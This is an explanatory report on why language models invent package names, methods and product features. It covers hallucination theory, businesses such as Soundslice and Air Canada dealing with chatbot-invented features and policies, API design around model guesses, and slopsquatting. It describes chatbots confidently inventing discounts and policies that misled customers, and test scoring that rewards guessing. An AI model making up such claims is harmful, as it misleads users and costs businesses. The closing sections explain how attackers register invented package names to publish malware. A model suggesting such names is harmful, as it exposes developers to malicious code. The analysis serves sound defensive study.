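Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

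error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that are one-time facts, and *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays *w* is 364, so 2/*w* is about half a percentage point. The term with *N* lowers the bound by about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million, so the bound is weak for small collections.

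The last term, *δ*, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a 70% probability. The first stage of training produces a *base model* and tends to make it calibrated. A base model with no information about someone's birthday therefore spreads its probability over many dates, and most of the dates it produces will be wrong.

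Kalai and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a model's error rate when it writes answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when researchers use its probabilities to sort answers into valid and invalid ones. This result fits *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), which describes invented packages as a blurred boundary between real names and plausible ones. In its example, Llama 3.1 8B listed real and invented packages together in an answer about weather-forecasting software.

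Models can often tell real package names from invented ones when asked directly. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models names from their own output and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama, which invented names most often of the four, called most names valid.

For methods, the best evidence that rare facts cause errors comes from the 2024 study by Jain and colleagues. They counted how often each cloud method appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code that model makers use for training. They then measured how often models called a suitable method with acceptable parameters:

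| Model | Over 100 appearances | 11–100 appearances | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |

More than half of the failures on rare methods were calls to methods that do not exist. For GPT-4o, that works out to about a third of all its attempts at rare methods. The small StarCoder2 model came fairly close to GPT-4o on common methods but fell far behind on rare ones.

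These models are now outdated, but Churilov's 2026 results hint at a similar pattern for packages. All five models invented more names for questions and packages that became popular in 2023 than for older ones. A more likely reason than a training cutoff is that people have written less about the newer packages, since the models came out between October 2025 and March 2026 and their training data probably extend well past 2023.

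### How far the theory covers package names

The 20% example doesn't give a minimum error rate for packages, because the theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers. Package names follow patterns, and a programming task may have several suitable packages or none. But whether a particular name has been registered is much more like a birthday, because you can't work it out from naming rules.

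When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. But naming patterns often suggest a single wrong package name, so a model repeats it and other models may produce it too.

The theorem also does not mean that finished products must make errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never invent anything if it answered only from a list of known answers and otherwise said "I don't know". Registries publish lists of package names, and *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that uses such a list to restrict the names a model can write. But a list can only show that a package exists, and that package may still be the wrong one or an attacker's.

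Kalai and colleagues blame the continued guessing partly on how developers test models. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software. They propose penalizing wrong answers and telling models the size of the penalty. With a nine-point penalty, guessing would raise a model's average score only when the guess had more than a 90% chance of being right.

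Coding tests have the same weakness. If a test accepts only working code, a model that correctly reports that no suitable package exists scores zero, just like a model whose program fails because it invented a package. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that they could have met, while most of their made-up answers came with no warning. Such scoring would encourage this behaviour, although the experiment did not test whether scoring caused it.

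### Does an invention show what developers expect?

An invention is useful design advice only if programmers would try the same name first. Agreement between several models doesn't show that they would, because models can agree for reasons that have little to do with programmers' expectations.

Different models can invent the same name because they all received the same prompt. If a model turns the comment "get latest upgrade details" into a method name, the name reflects the comment's wording more than what the library's users want. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in results and the choice of model only 15%. Thirty-three of the 270 prompts fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. Researchers can check for this by rewording the request. If the invented name changes with the wording, it probably came from the prompt.

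Measurement errors can also make models appear to agree on invented names. The Rust study compared pairs of models by dividing the number of names that both produced by the number that either produced. The average was 0.44 for supposed confusions with the standard library and 0.16 for other inventions. The study suggests that gaps in the training data may explain the higher overlap, but if many of the supposed confusions were actually correct code, the models may just have been using the same standard types. Correct import lines had similarly inflated Churilov's earlier list of universal names.

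Real agreement may come from shared training data. On the same measure, Churilov's five models averaged 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from different companies, scored 0.34, while Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet scored 0.18. Data held by a single company therefore seem to explain little of the agreement, though public web pages that every company collects could explain more. Churilov considers shared data and similar naming habits as explanations, and concludes that the results cannot separate them.

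Researchers could search for an invented name in public code and web pages from before the model's training. If an old tutorial contains the name, the model may have copied a mistake. If the search finds nothing, that would be good evidence that the model made up the name itself only if its developers had published all of its training data.

Another approach is to write a new library and ask models to guess its methods before anyone has published anything about it, so that no tutorial could have misled them. If models from several companies guess the same method even when the request is reworded, the guess probably reflects a general convention.

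Models may share a convention that people don't expect, so the most direct test is to ask programmers who have never used the library what they would type. None of these studies did so. The test is getting harder, because programmers who use AI assistants may have picked up the invented names from them. Forum questions and registry logs from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would largely avoid this problem, since anyone trying the same name then did not get it from a chatbot.

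## When do companies build a feature that a model invented?

Few companies have said publicly that they built a feature because a model invented it. The best-documented case is Soundslice, which in 2025 added a feature that was harmless, took little work to build and was close to what the site already did. In 2023, the mapping company OpenCage refused to add a service that ChatGPT had invented, because it was impossible to build.

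### Soundslice builds it

Adrian Holovaty, a co-creator of the web framework Django, launched Soundslice in 2012. The site has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit, and Holovaty watches its error logs to see which images give poor results. Holovaty (2025) recounts in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that screenshots of ChatGPT conversations began to appear in these logs in the months before July 2025.

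The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music typed in keyboard characters, with rows of dashes for the strings and numbers showing which fret to press. Soundslice had never supported this format. PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development* quotes Holovaty's estimate of 5 to 10 such images a day for a month or two, or roughly 150 to 600 in total.

Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to enter its tablature into Soundslice. Other people had received the same instructions, created accounts to hear their music, and got an error.

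The uploads were too few to strain the site or cost much to store. Holovaty said in a TechCrunch interview, which BusinessGhana reprinted as *ChatGPT hallucinated about music app Soundslice so often*, that the main harm was to Soundslice's reputation because new users arrived with a false expectation. He saw three options. He could ignore the uploads and let people stay frustrated. He could put banners on the site saying that the feature did not exist, which he thought out of proportion to the problem. Or he could spend a few hours writing an importer.

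He wrote the importer, which had been near the bottom of his list of software to write that year, and changed the scanner's on-screen text to mention it. (There was also a cheaper option. The uploads themselves showed who had been misled, so the site could have explained the mistake to those people alone. But they would still have had no way to hear their music.)

A few hours of programming made ChatGPT's claim roughly true, but the importer is limited. ASCII tablature doesn't specify how long each note lasts, and more programming would not recover that information, so Soundslice imports every note as a quarter note, always in 4/4 time and C major. The importer handles four aspects of notation, including barlines and slides, out of the 13 listed on Soundslice's help page. Users have to add bends, lyrics and chord names themselves.

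Holovaty was glad to add a useful tool but felt forced into it because of ChatGPT. "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?" he asked.

### OpenCage refuses

OpenCage, a German company, sells a geocoding API, which converts place names into coordinates and back. The API cannot locate a phone from its number. OpenCage (2022) had to explain this in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, because YouTube tutorials were presenting a short Python script as a way to locate any phone.

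The script did run, which probably made the tutorials convincing. It converted the country code at the start of the number into a country name, such as +91 into "India", and sent that name to OpenCage. For every Indian number, OpenCage correctly returned the same point in the middle of India, and people complained that the phone wasn't there. OpenCage explained that locating a phone requires an app running on it, with the user's permission to read its position.

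ChatGPT recommended OpenCage for phone lookup, a feature the company did not offer, and supplied Python code to paste. In January 2023, some new customers began to answer "ChatGPT" when the sign-up form asked how they had heard of OpenCage. Such sign-ups became steady over the next eight weeks, but many of these customers sent only a handful of requests during their free trial and then stopped. When OpenCage asked them why, a few replied that it didn't work. The company was soon getting support requests about phone lookup every day.

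The company called the problem several orders of magnitude bigger than the one the videos had caused, but it gave no counts, so it may have just meant "much bigger". In its 2023 post, it recalled only a handful of frustrated sign-ups from the videos, although in its 2022 post it had complained of more and more support requests.

OpenCage did not change its product. It published a post it could point disappointed users to, and admitted that it didn't know how to solve the problem. The Decoder's *Company wins customers via ChatGPT* presented the story as a warning about relying on ChatGPT for research. Even if OpenCage had been able to locate a phone from its number alone, it would have had a good reason not to offer the service, because people could have used it to track others without their consent.

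### Pizza discounts and tech support

Models also invent offers for businesses that don't sell software. In August 2025 Google's AI was showing people deals that Stefanina's, a family-owned pizzeria, had never offered, including a second pizza for $4 with a small one at the regular price. According to PMQ, a pizza trade magazine, the owners wrote on Facebook that customers were yelling at employees and that the restaurant would not honour the deals.

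The news site 404 Media, which reported on Soundslice in 2025, later had a similar problem. In *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems*, Koebler (2026) describes a stream of AI-written emails begging the newsroom for help, and blames big technology companies for not providing customer service. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) reports that the site received dozens of these emails over several months, and that its staff reviewed a few conversations in which ChatGPT suggested the site. 404 Media did not estimate how often this happens.

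| Business | What the model invented | Could the business provide it? | Cost or possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundslice | Playback of ASCII tablature | Yes, except for the rhythms | A few hours of work, then upkeep |
| OpenCage | A phone's location from its number | No | Secret tracking of people, if it worked |
| Stefanina's | Cheap second pizzas | Yes | Lost income on every order |
| 404 Media | Technical support | Only by becoming a different business | Staff time, and bad advice from people without access to the accounts or products |

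People wanted all four of these things, so demand doesn't explain why only Soundslice built what the model had invented. Cost explains it much better. Soundslice could write the importer once and let any number of people use it, while Stefanina's would have had to cover the invented discount on every pizza it sold that way. Soundslice also had more to gain from the people who came for the feature, because anyone who wants to hear guitar tablature might well use the rest of a music-learning site, whereas someone trying to trace a phone has little use for a geocoding service.

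### Asking the model's maker for a correction

A company could also ask the model's maker to stop the model from making the false claim, which would help people before they signed up. None of these four businesses has reported that this worked. Stefanina's contacted Google and considered the responses inadequate. Willison, commenting on Holovaty's post in 2025, thought building the feature was easier than convincing OpenAI to patch ChatGPT.

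The closest example of a correction is OpenAI's own support bot, which had wrongly told a journalist that users could report a bug from inside the ChatGPT app. In later tests, the bot immediately said they could not and asked for a description to pass on to the developers. The evidence is weak because it comes from *OpenAI's personal assist bot has no thought how ChatGPT works*, a garbled copy of a news article, and doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI fixed the answer on purpose. OpenAI also had control over both the bot and the app, which an outside company would not have.

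### When the chatbot is the company's own

A company has less freedom to refuse when the false promise comes from its own website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for a partial refund and did not get one.

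In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation (Rivers, 2024). To prove this, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this a remarkable submission, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Rivers saw no reason customers should check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

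The tribunal required Air Canada to compensate one customer, but not to adopt the policy its chatbot had described. The airline could then correct the chatbot, so the decision gives companies a reason to fix such errors but not to build what the chatbot promised.

It is also unclear whether a language model was involved. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the answer may have come from a fixed script. A script would not have changed the result, because Rivers based the decision on who ran the website, not on how the software produced its answers. The lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

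The same reasoning would be hard to apply to Soundslice or OpenCage, because neither company ran ChatGPT or published its answers. A disappointed user would struggle to show that either had made a false statement. But once Soundslice built the feature and said on its own site that it could import tablature, it became responsible for the accuracy of that claim, which is a good reason to list what the importer cannot do.

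Companies' own chatbots have continued to invent policies and offers. When a support bot for the code editor Cursor invented a company policy, the company lost customers and suffered some damage to its reputation, according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, argues that a business should stand behind what its chatbot says. It cites an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about a shop whose chat assistant invented an 80% discount, which a customer used to order more than £8,000 of goods. If the post is accurate, honouring an invented offer can cost far more than Air Canada had to pay.

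### Was Soundslice the first?

Holovaty wrote that, to his knowledge, no company had previously developed a feature because ChatGPT was wrongly telling people it existed. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* also reported that the case may have been the first. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems going wrong, lists the case as an incident but does not establish whether it was the first.

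OpenCage's trouble began more than two years earlier, but the company built nothing in response, so its case doesn't contradict the claim. The database company Instant and the task tracker Beads have adopted names that models guessed, but only for methods and commands used by programmers and their agents. No earlier case of a company building a product feature that a model invented seems to be on record.

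Soundslice is the first documented case, but an earlier company might have built a feature that a chatbot invented without knowing it. People who ask for a missing feature don't usually mention where they heard about it. Holovaty found out only because users uploaded pictures of their chatbot conversations, and OpenCage only because its sign-up form happened to ask. Another company could have received a few dozen requests for the same feature, taken them for ordinary customer feedback and built it. There may be no way to find out whether this happened before Soundslice.

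### Did ChatGPT find the demand or create it?

On the favourable view, the feature ChatGPT invented revealed real demand. Guitarists were sharing ASCII tablature long before chatbots, and it's reasonable for someone who has some to want to hear it. Holovaty had run Soundslice for more than a decade without seriously considering the format. The uploads gave him evidence he would not otherwise have had, from people who had made the effort to create an account. He described his decision to support the format as meeting the market demand.

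According to 404 Media, many of the screenshots in the error logs showed ChatGPT writing the tablature and then sending the user to Soundslice with it. ChatGPT had therefore both written the music in an awkward format and led users to believe that Soundslice could play it. The users did want to hear the music, but if ChatGPT had written it in a format that Soundslice already accepted, many of them would not have needed the new importer.

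It is clearer with OpenCage that the demand came first, because people were already trying to locate phones with the tutorials' script in 2022. ChatGPT then sent many more of them to OpenCage, which could not help. The case also shows why demand alone is a poor reason to build a feature, since people can want something that is impossible or would harm someone else.

Several programmers on the forum Hacker News compared ChatGPT to an overeager salesperson who promises customers a feature and leaves the developers to deliver it. Holovaty found the comparison apt, but it fits Air Canada's chatbot better, because a company chooses its salespeople, profits from their sales and can tell them to stop. Soundslice did not choose ChatGPT to represent it and had no practical way to correct it, yet Soundslice, not OpenAI, had to deal with the consequences of the mistake.

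In this case the importer took only a few hours to build, plus whatever work it needs in future. Critics worry more about who decides what companies build. In a short comment on 404 Media's story, Greenhalgh (2025) called the case a good and scary example of language models shaping reality instead of reflecting it. Some developers call building features that models invent "gaslight-driven development". A small company that built whatever a popular chatbot attributed to it would spend its time on the chatbot's most frequent errors and delay the features its existing customers had asked for.

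Usage figures could show which view fits Soundslice better. If many people now import tablature that they found elsewhere or wrote themselves, ChatGPT's invention revealed a need that Holovaty had underestimated. If nearly all imported tablature still comes from ChatGPT, the importer mainly fixes a problem that ChatGPT caused. Holovaty's post, published when the importer was new, contains no such figures.

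## Should programmers' interfaces match what models guess?

Adding a method that models keep inventing is usually sensible if it is just another name for something the library already does and nobody could take it to mean anything else. The best evidence comes from experiments with people in the 1980s and with small models in 2025. Instant and Beads are more recent examples of projects that adopted names models guessed, but their developers' accounts don't include error rates.

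A maintainer who adds an alias may have to keep it for years, because removing it would break any programs that use it. The decision still looks easier than the one Soundslice faced, because an alias may take only one line of code.

### People rarely choose the same word

Users guessed wrong names long before language models existed. In the 1980s people ran much of their software by typing commands, and they got an error if they didn't know the right word. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) found in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* that two people favoured the same word for a thing less than 20% of the time in each of the five subject areas they studied. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range as 7% to 18% and lists words people might try when they want to remove a file, including "delete", "erase", "kill" and "trash".

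A made-up example shows what such low agreement means for a designer. Suppose 30% of people would type `delete`, 20% `remove` and 10% `erase`, while the other 40% divide evenly among 20 rarer words. The chance that two people type the same word is the sum of the squared shares:

0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 20 × 0.02² ≈ 0.15

When a designer picks a word the way any user would, about 85% of users get an error. Picking the most popular word lowers that to 70%, and accepting the three most popular lowers it to 40%. Each extra word after that helps only 2% of users, so reaching 20% takes ten more.

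As a remedy, Furnas and colleagues proposed accepting many more aliases than designers usually did. They wrote in their introduction, which Durusau (2010) quotes in *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"*, that good alias lists can raise success rates three- to fivefold. But according to Brennan, even 20 synonyms for a command brought the success rate to only about 80%.

Aliases also collide, because people use the same word for different things. Brennan reports that in an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. A system that accepts every word anyone tries will therefore often run the wrong command.

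Models' guesses may be easier to accommodate than people's, because models repeat the same guesses more often. In Churilov's study, a small fraction of the invented package names accounted for many of the occurrences. If invented methods follow a similar pattern, a few aliases could catch a large share of the failed calls.

### A mail program built from failed commands

Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984), at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, designed a mail program around what beginners typed. They asked 67 people who had never used email to complete eight tasks on a command line with no menus, help or documentation. When the software didn't recognise a command, a hidden operator could type the correct one, and the participant carried on as if the original had worked. The researchers studied the logs and kept revising the software.

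The first version recognized 7% of the 1,070 commands that participants came up with on their own, and the final version recognized 76%. This comparison favors the final version, because many of those commands had inspired the changes. But the software also did much better with new participants, recognizing on average 3% of the commands from people who used the first version and 80% from those who used the last. Some of that gain may have come from a short demonstration of how to issue a command, which the researchers added midway through the study.

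The most useful of the 30 changes was to accept the three most common synonyms for each command and term. A third of all commands needed this change, while fewer than 0.5% needed the software to accept "Mr.", "Mrs." or "Ms." before a name. The designers' intuitions had been poor. No participant ever typed the original name of the most frequently used command.

When people referred to a message as "#3" or "memo 3" instead of "3", the researchers wrote a general rule for message numbers rather than an alias for each failed command. Separate aliases would have missed the next variation.

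### Instant and Beads

Instant's database originally used `tx.update` both to add a record and to change an existing one. Niki Tonsky, a programmer at Instant, writes that models kept using `tx.create` instead, which didn't exist, so the team added it. Instant's *Writing data* guide now recommends `create` for adding records, whereas another version, presumably from before the change, recommends `update`.

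The new method, `create`, stops with an error if a record with the same ID already exists, while `update` by default changes the existing record or creates a new one if none exists. A programmer who writes `create` therefore gets what the name suggests and cannot overwrite an old record by accident.

Tonsky argues for following the models because they were trained on millions of other interfaces and suggest what every developer would think of first. That is believable for `create`, since databases commonly have separate operations for creating and updating records. Tonsky also thinks models make useful test users. Developers who misuse a library tend to blame themselves, read the documentation and fix their code, so the maintainers may never hear about the problem. Maintainers can use ChatGPT to see a beginner's mistakes whenever they like.

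Tonsky concedes that models won't understand a new and unique design, but doubts that many developers are building one and suggests that an interface may be the wrong place to be clever.

Steve Yegge went much further with Beads, a task tracker for coding agents. Quoted by Willison (2026), he describes spending four months adding whatever commands the agents tried, to "make their hallucinations real". Beads now has over 100 subcommands, along with aliases and alternative syntax, and Yegge says that nearly every guess by an agent is correct. He calls this "Desire Paths" design, after the tracks that walkers wear across grass where there is no path. Like slopsquatting, this approach makes invented names real, but the software's own developer does it to help users.

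Yegge reports that agents now need much less prompting to use Beads. The aliases may explain only part of this change, because the models were also improving. In Software Engineering Daily's *Episode 1908* (2026), Yegge says that Gas Town, his system for running many agents at once, could not have launched without Claude Opus 4.5, which came out during those four months.

In the same interview, Yegge argues that models work best with interfaces that have long been in their training data. Gas Town's agents therefore message each other through a kind of email. Borrowing a whole familiar interface could prevent many wrong guesses, leaving fewer to collect and turn into aliases.

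### Testing an interface by letting a model guess

A maintainer can run a version of the 1984 experiment with models as the users. The maintainer gives a model a short description of the library and a task, but no documentation, and runs the code it writes. The library records every failed call. This works best before the library has become popular, because a model that has already learned the interface doesn't have to guess.

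The tasks should not suggest method names. Good and colleagues, for instance, asked people to "get rid of" a memo so that the instructions wouldn't supply the command. They also excluded repeated attempts at the same command from their count. Repeats should be excluded for agents too, since a stuck agent may try the same wrong call 20 times.

Next, the maintainer groups the failed calls by what the model was trying to do. Suppose a small library for reserving meeting rooms has two methods. `book(room, start, end)` makes a booking, and `cancel(id)` calls it off but keeps a record of it. Three models attempt 100 tasks each and produce 240 failed calls. (The library and all the counts are invented for illustration.)

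| What the models wrote | Failed calls | What they were trying to do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_booking(...)` | 96 | Make a booking | Add an alias for `book` |
| `delete_booking(id)` | 54 | Call off a meeting, or erase its record | Return a helpful error |
| `book(room, "3pm", "4pm")` | 48 | Book a room for today | Show the full date format in the documentation |
| `check_availability(room)` | 30 | See whether a room is free | Redesign the library to offer this |
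| Various single guesses | 12 | Various | Do nothing |

An alias for `create_booking` is safe because the name can hardly mean anything else, and it would remove 40% of the failures. An alias from `delete_booking` to `cancel` would remove another 22%, but it would be a mistake. If a user asked an agent to erase someone's personal data, the agent would report success while the record stayed in the database. An error message explaining that `cancel` keeps the record would instead let the agent or the user decide what to do.

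Good error messages are specific. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) describes compiler-style messages that show agents which field caused the problem. For the third row, such a message could point to `start` and give an example of a valid date and time, which would help models that never read the documentation.

The library has no function for checking availability, so adding one takes design work. The maintainer should add it only if it would also help the library's users, not just because three models guessed that it existed.

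After making the changes, the maintainer should repeat the test with new tasks and different wording, to rule out names that came from the prompt. The maintainer should also check what the successful calls did, because a log of errors leaves out calls that ran but did the wrong thing. Another useful test is to show a model code that uses the library and ask what the code does. A wrong answer suggests that a name is misleading.

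### How much does matching the guesses help?

The closest thing to a controlled test with models is *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, by Lee, Song and colleagues (2025). They noticed that small models often call plausible tools that don't exist, even when given a list of the real ones, so they renamed the tools to suit each model.

For each tool, they showed the model a description and had it suggest 32 names. They then chose the name that was spelled nearly the same as the most other suggestions. Two names counted as nearly the same if the number of single-character edits between them was at most a fifth of the length of the longest suggestion (four edits if that was 20 characters long). A lookup table connected the new names to the original tools, which stayed as they were.

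With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B called 80% fewer non-existent tools on the MetaTool test, and its accuracy at choosing between similar tools rose from 61.5% to 70.4%. The effect was much smaller in a simulation of retail customer service, where the model had to complete whole tasks in conversation with a user. Errors with invented tool names fell from 115 to 98, or 15%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

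Much of the improvement on MetaTool probably came from replacing bad names, regardless of who chose the new ones. The researchers also had two people with software engineering backgrounds give the tools more intuitive names. On all four parts of the test, Llama 3.1 8B scored within three percentage points of its results with its own names. One of the original tools, which turns text into ASCII lettering, was called Figlet, and almost any descriptive name would have been easier to guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using clear names than for copying a model's guesses.

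It also suggests that names that suit models need not be bad for people. Three people with software development experience compared the old and new names of 199 tools without knowing which was which. They found the new name easier to understand in 52% of comparisons and the old one in 10%. The new names did worse where the old ones were already clear. For example, the raters preferred the old name `ProductComparison` to the vaguer `compare_options`.

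Names that suited one model generally helped others too, so a library probably doesn't need separate aliases for each model. The gains were usually smaller for larger models. GPT-4.1 mini still gained 12 percentage points on tasks that needed several tools, but it is well behind the models that agents use in late 2026.

There is less evidence for the other benefit, that models' guesses show how a beginner sees an interface. Rating a name as clear is different from guessing it, and neither Tonsky nor Lee and colleagues compared models' wrong guesses with those of programmers new to a library. For now, the claim rests on the experience of developers who have tried the approach.

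### What the extra names cost

Every alias gives the maintainer more to test and support. Yegge told Software Engineering Daily that he has to keep all of Beads and Gas Town in his head, and that developers should aggressively remove features that aren't useful enough. Aliases are hard to remove, though, because a maintainer often can't tell which programs depend on them.

Users in the 1984 experiment liked the version that accepted more commands. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' average rating rose from 0.24 for the first version to 2.36 for the last. Eight experienced computer users also liked the final version, and finished the tasks in nine minutes on average. But none of these people had to read a list of all the synonyms. A maintainer can also spare programmers that list by accepting aliases without documenting them, although programmers will still find the aliases in each other's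 code and wonder whether two names do different things.

A misleading alias can do more harm than a missing one, because the user gets no warning. In the mail experiment, several participants typed "print" to see a message on the screen, and the software treated this as a request for a paper copy. When others typed "To Dennis Wixon" to send Wixon a message, the software listed the messages already sent to him. These mistakes were harmless, but a similar mistake with `delete` might not be.

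People also learn the right word from an error message, while an alias lets them keep using the wrong one. Brennan describes an experiment in which people typed questions to a database. If the system silently answered with a different word from theirs, they switched to its word 37% of the time. If it first asked something like "by college, do you mean school?", they switched 94% of the time. A model can learn from an error during a session, but it usually doesn't carry the correction into the next one unless someone has saved it in the agent's instructions. The same error may therefore recur in thousands of sessions, which makes aliases more worthwhile for agents than for people.

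The drawback that is hardest to measure is the pressure against new designs. Instant's original `update` was a reasonable design because it both created and updated records, so programmers didn't have to check whether a record existed. If maintainers always change their interfaces to match what models generate, unusual designs like this will become rarer, even when they are better. Models may add to the pressure by steering programmers towards libraries in their training data. Tonsky offers no evidence that maintainers have given up good designs because of this pressure.

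One way to reduce the pressure is to give agents a separate interface. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) proposes building command-line interfaces for agents from the release histories of desktop applications. Developers keep rearranging an application's menus and buttons while its core functions stay much the same, so the history helps to identify those functions. Each function then becomes a single command with a standard description. People keep the interface designed for them, but the developers have a second one to maintain.

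### Giving the model documentation instead

A maintainer can also leave the names alone and give models the current documentation. Some projects publish a plain-text guide for models, often in a file named `llms.txt`. Some coding tools search for relevant documentation and add it to the prompt before the model answers, which is called *retrieval*. Unlike an alias, documentation can explain a new design and covers parameters and behaviour as well as names.

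In an experiment by Ashik and colleagues on recently changed Python libraries, documentation helped models a good deal on average but sometimes made their results worse. For 128 functions whose name, parameters or output had changed, CodeLlama 13B wrote 44 working examples from a short description of the change and only 17 when it also had the full documentation. Asking the model to reason first and then check its own code raised the number to 77. GPT-4o mini's total fell from 94 to 87 with the documentation and rose to 96 with the same instructions.

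Code that belongs to a single project is harder still, because models have seen little or none of it in training. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025), four models still invented methods at an average rate of 44% when given references to the project's real methods. Adding randomly chosen project files to the prompt worked better than retrieving similar pieces of code, but a large project has too many files to include them all.

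Newer models probably make better use of documentation than the ones in these experiments. But Ashik and colleagues gave each model exactly the right page, which a real retrieval system would have to find first. Neither experiment tested files like `llms.txt`, so the results don't show whether that format works better than ordinary documentation.

Lee and colleagues compared the effects of better tool names and better descriptions. Llama 3.2 3B chose correctly between similar tools 55.0% of the time with the original names and descriptions. Renaming the tools raised this to 65.7%, while rewriting their descriptions for clarity lowered it to 45.3%. Some of the Qwen models gained more from the new descriptions than from the new names. On a second test, most models did best with both changes, so maintainers should improve both the names and the documentation if they can.

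Documentation helps only if the model reads it, and many programmers paste in code that a chatbot wrote without consulting it. When that code calls an invented method, the problem can only be addressed in the library itself, through an alias or a clear error message.

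## Have attackers registered invented package names?

At least one attacker probably has, but the attack looks rare so far. In April 2026 a model invented an npm package name, and within about six months somebody had registered the name and published malware under it. Nobody has publicly documented a victim who installed a malicious package because a model had invented its name. Security companies have described two large npm campaigns as slopsquatting, PhantomRaven in 2025 and WEL1DROPPER in August 2026, but the companies did not show that models had invented the package names.

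### What would prove a case

Attackers gave malicious packages plausible names long before language models wrote code, so a plausible name proves little. A complete case of slopsquatting has five parts:

1. A model invented the name independently, without getting it from the attacker's web pages or the user's prompt.
2. The name was free at the time.
3. Someone registered it afterwards.
4. The package was malicious.
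5. Victims installed it because a model had named it.

The first three points require a dated record of the model's output. Once a package is online, models can find it through web search or learn its name in training, so a model that suggests the name a year later may just be repeating it. Output from an older model, trained before the registration, would be better evidence.

Two incidents that the technology news site The Register described in 2025 involved both AI and malware but fail the test. In January 2025, Google's AI search summaries suggested a malicious npm package that imitated the real package async-mutex. The malicious package already existed, so the AI was repeating a name an attacker had chosen. In the other incident, an attacker used ChatGPT to produce thousands of realistic variations on real package names. ChatGPT wrote those names only because the attacker asked for them,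 and it might never suggest them to a developer.

The table applies the five points to the main cases. "Unknown" means nobody recorded whether a model had produced the names before someone registered them.

| Case | A model invented the name | The name was free then | Someone registered it afterwards | The package was malicious | Victims came through a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli, 2023–24 | Yes | Yes | Yes, a researcher | No | Not shown |
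| PhantomRaven, including unused-imports, 2025–26 | Not shown | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Not shown |
| WEL1DROPPER, 2026 | Not shown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Not shown |
| One npm package in Churilov's study, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not shown |

### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

In 2023, Bar Lanyado of the security company Vulcan Cyber put 457 programming questions to GPT-3.5, which invented at least one package in almost 30% of its answers. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (March 2024) reports a larger test that Lanyado ran for another company, Lasso Security. Lanyado put 47,803 "how to" questions, covering five programming languages, to four models. The models invented packages in 22% to 65% of their answers, even though the standard prompt told them to admit when they didn't know an answer.

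One name, `huggingface-cli`, kept coming up. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool with this name. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* explains that the tool comes inside a package called `huggingface_hub`. Nobody had published a PyPI package called `huggingface-cli`, so Lanyado registered the name in December 2023 and uploaded an empty package.

Some downloads of any new package come from automated tools, such as security scanners that fetch everything on the registry. Lanyado estimated how many by uploading a second package under a nonsense name that no developer would want. After allowing for these downloads, Lanyado counted more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news article about the test, reports more than 15,000 for the same period.

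The nonsense package was a sensible control, but it could measure only downloads by machines that download every package. A company server that builds a program 20 times a day and installs huggingface-cli each time would add 20 downloads a day to that package's count and none to the nonsense package's.

The control also couldn't distinguish people who had followed a model's suggestion from those who had guessed the name themselves. Such guesses are likely because anyone who had used the `huggingface-cli` command might assume that the package had the same name. The news article mentions user error and bad advice on forums as other possible sources of the downloads.

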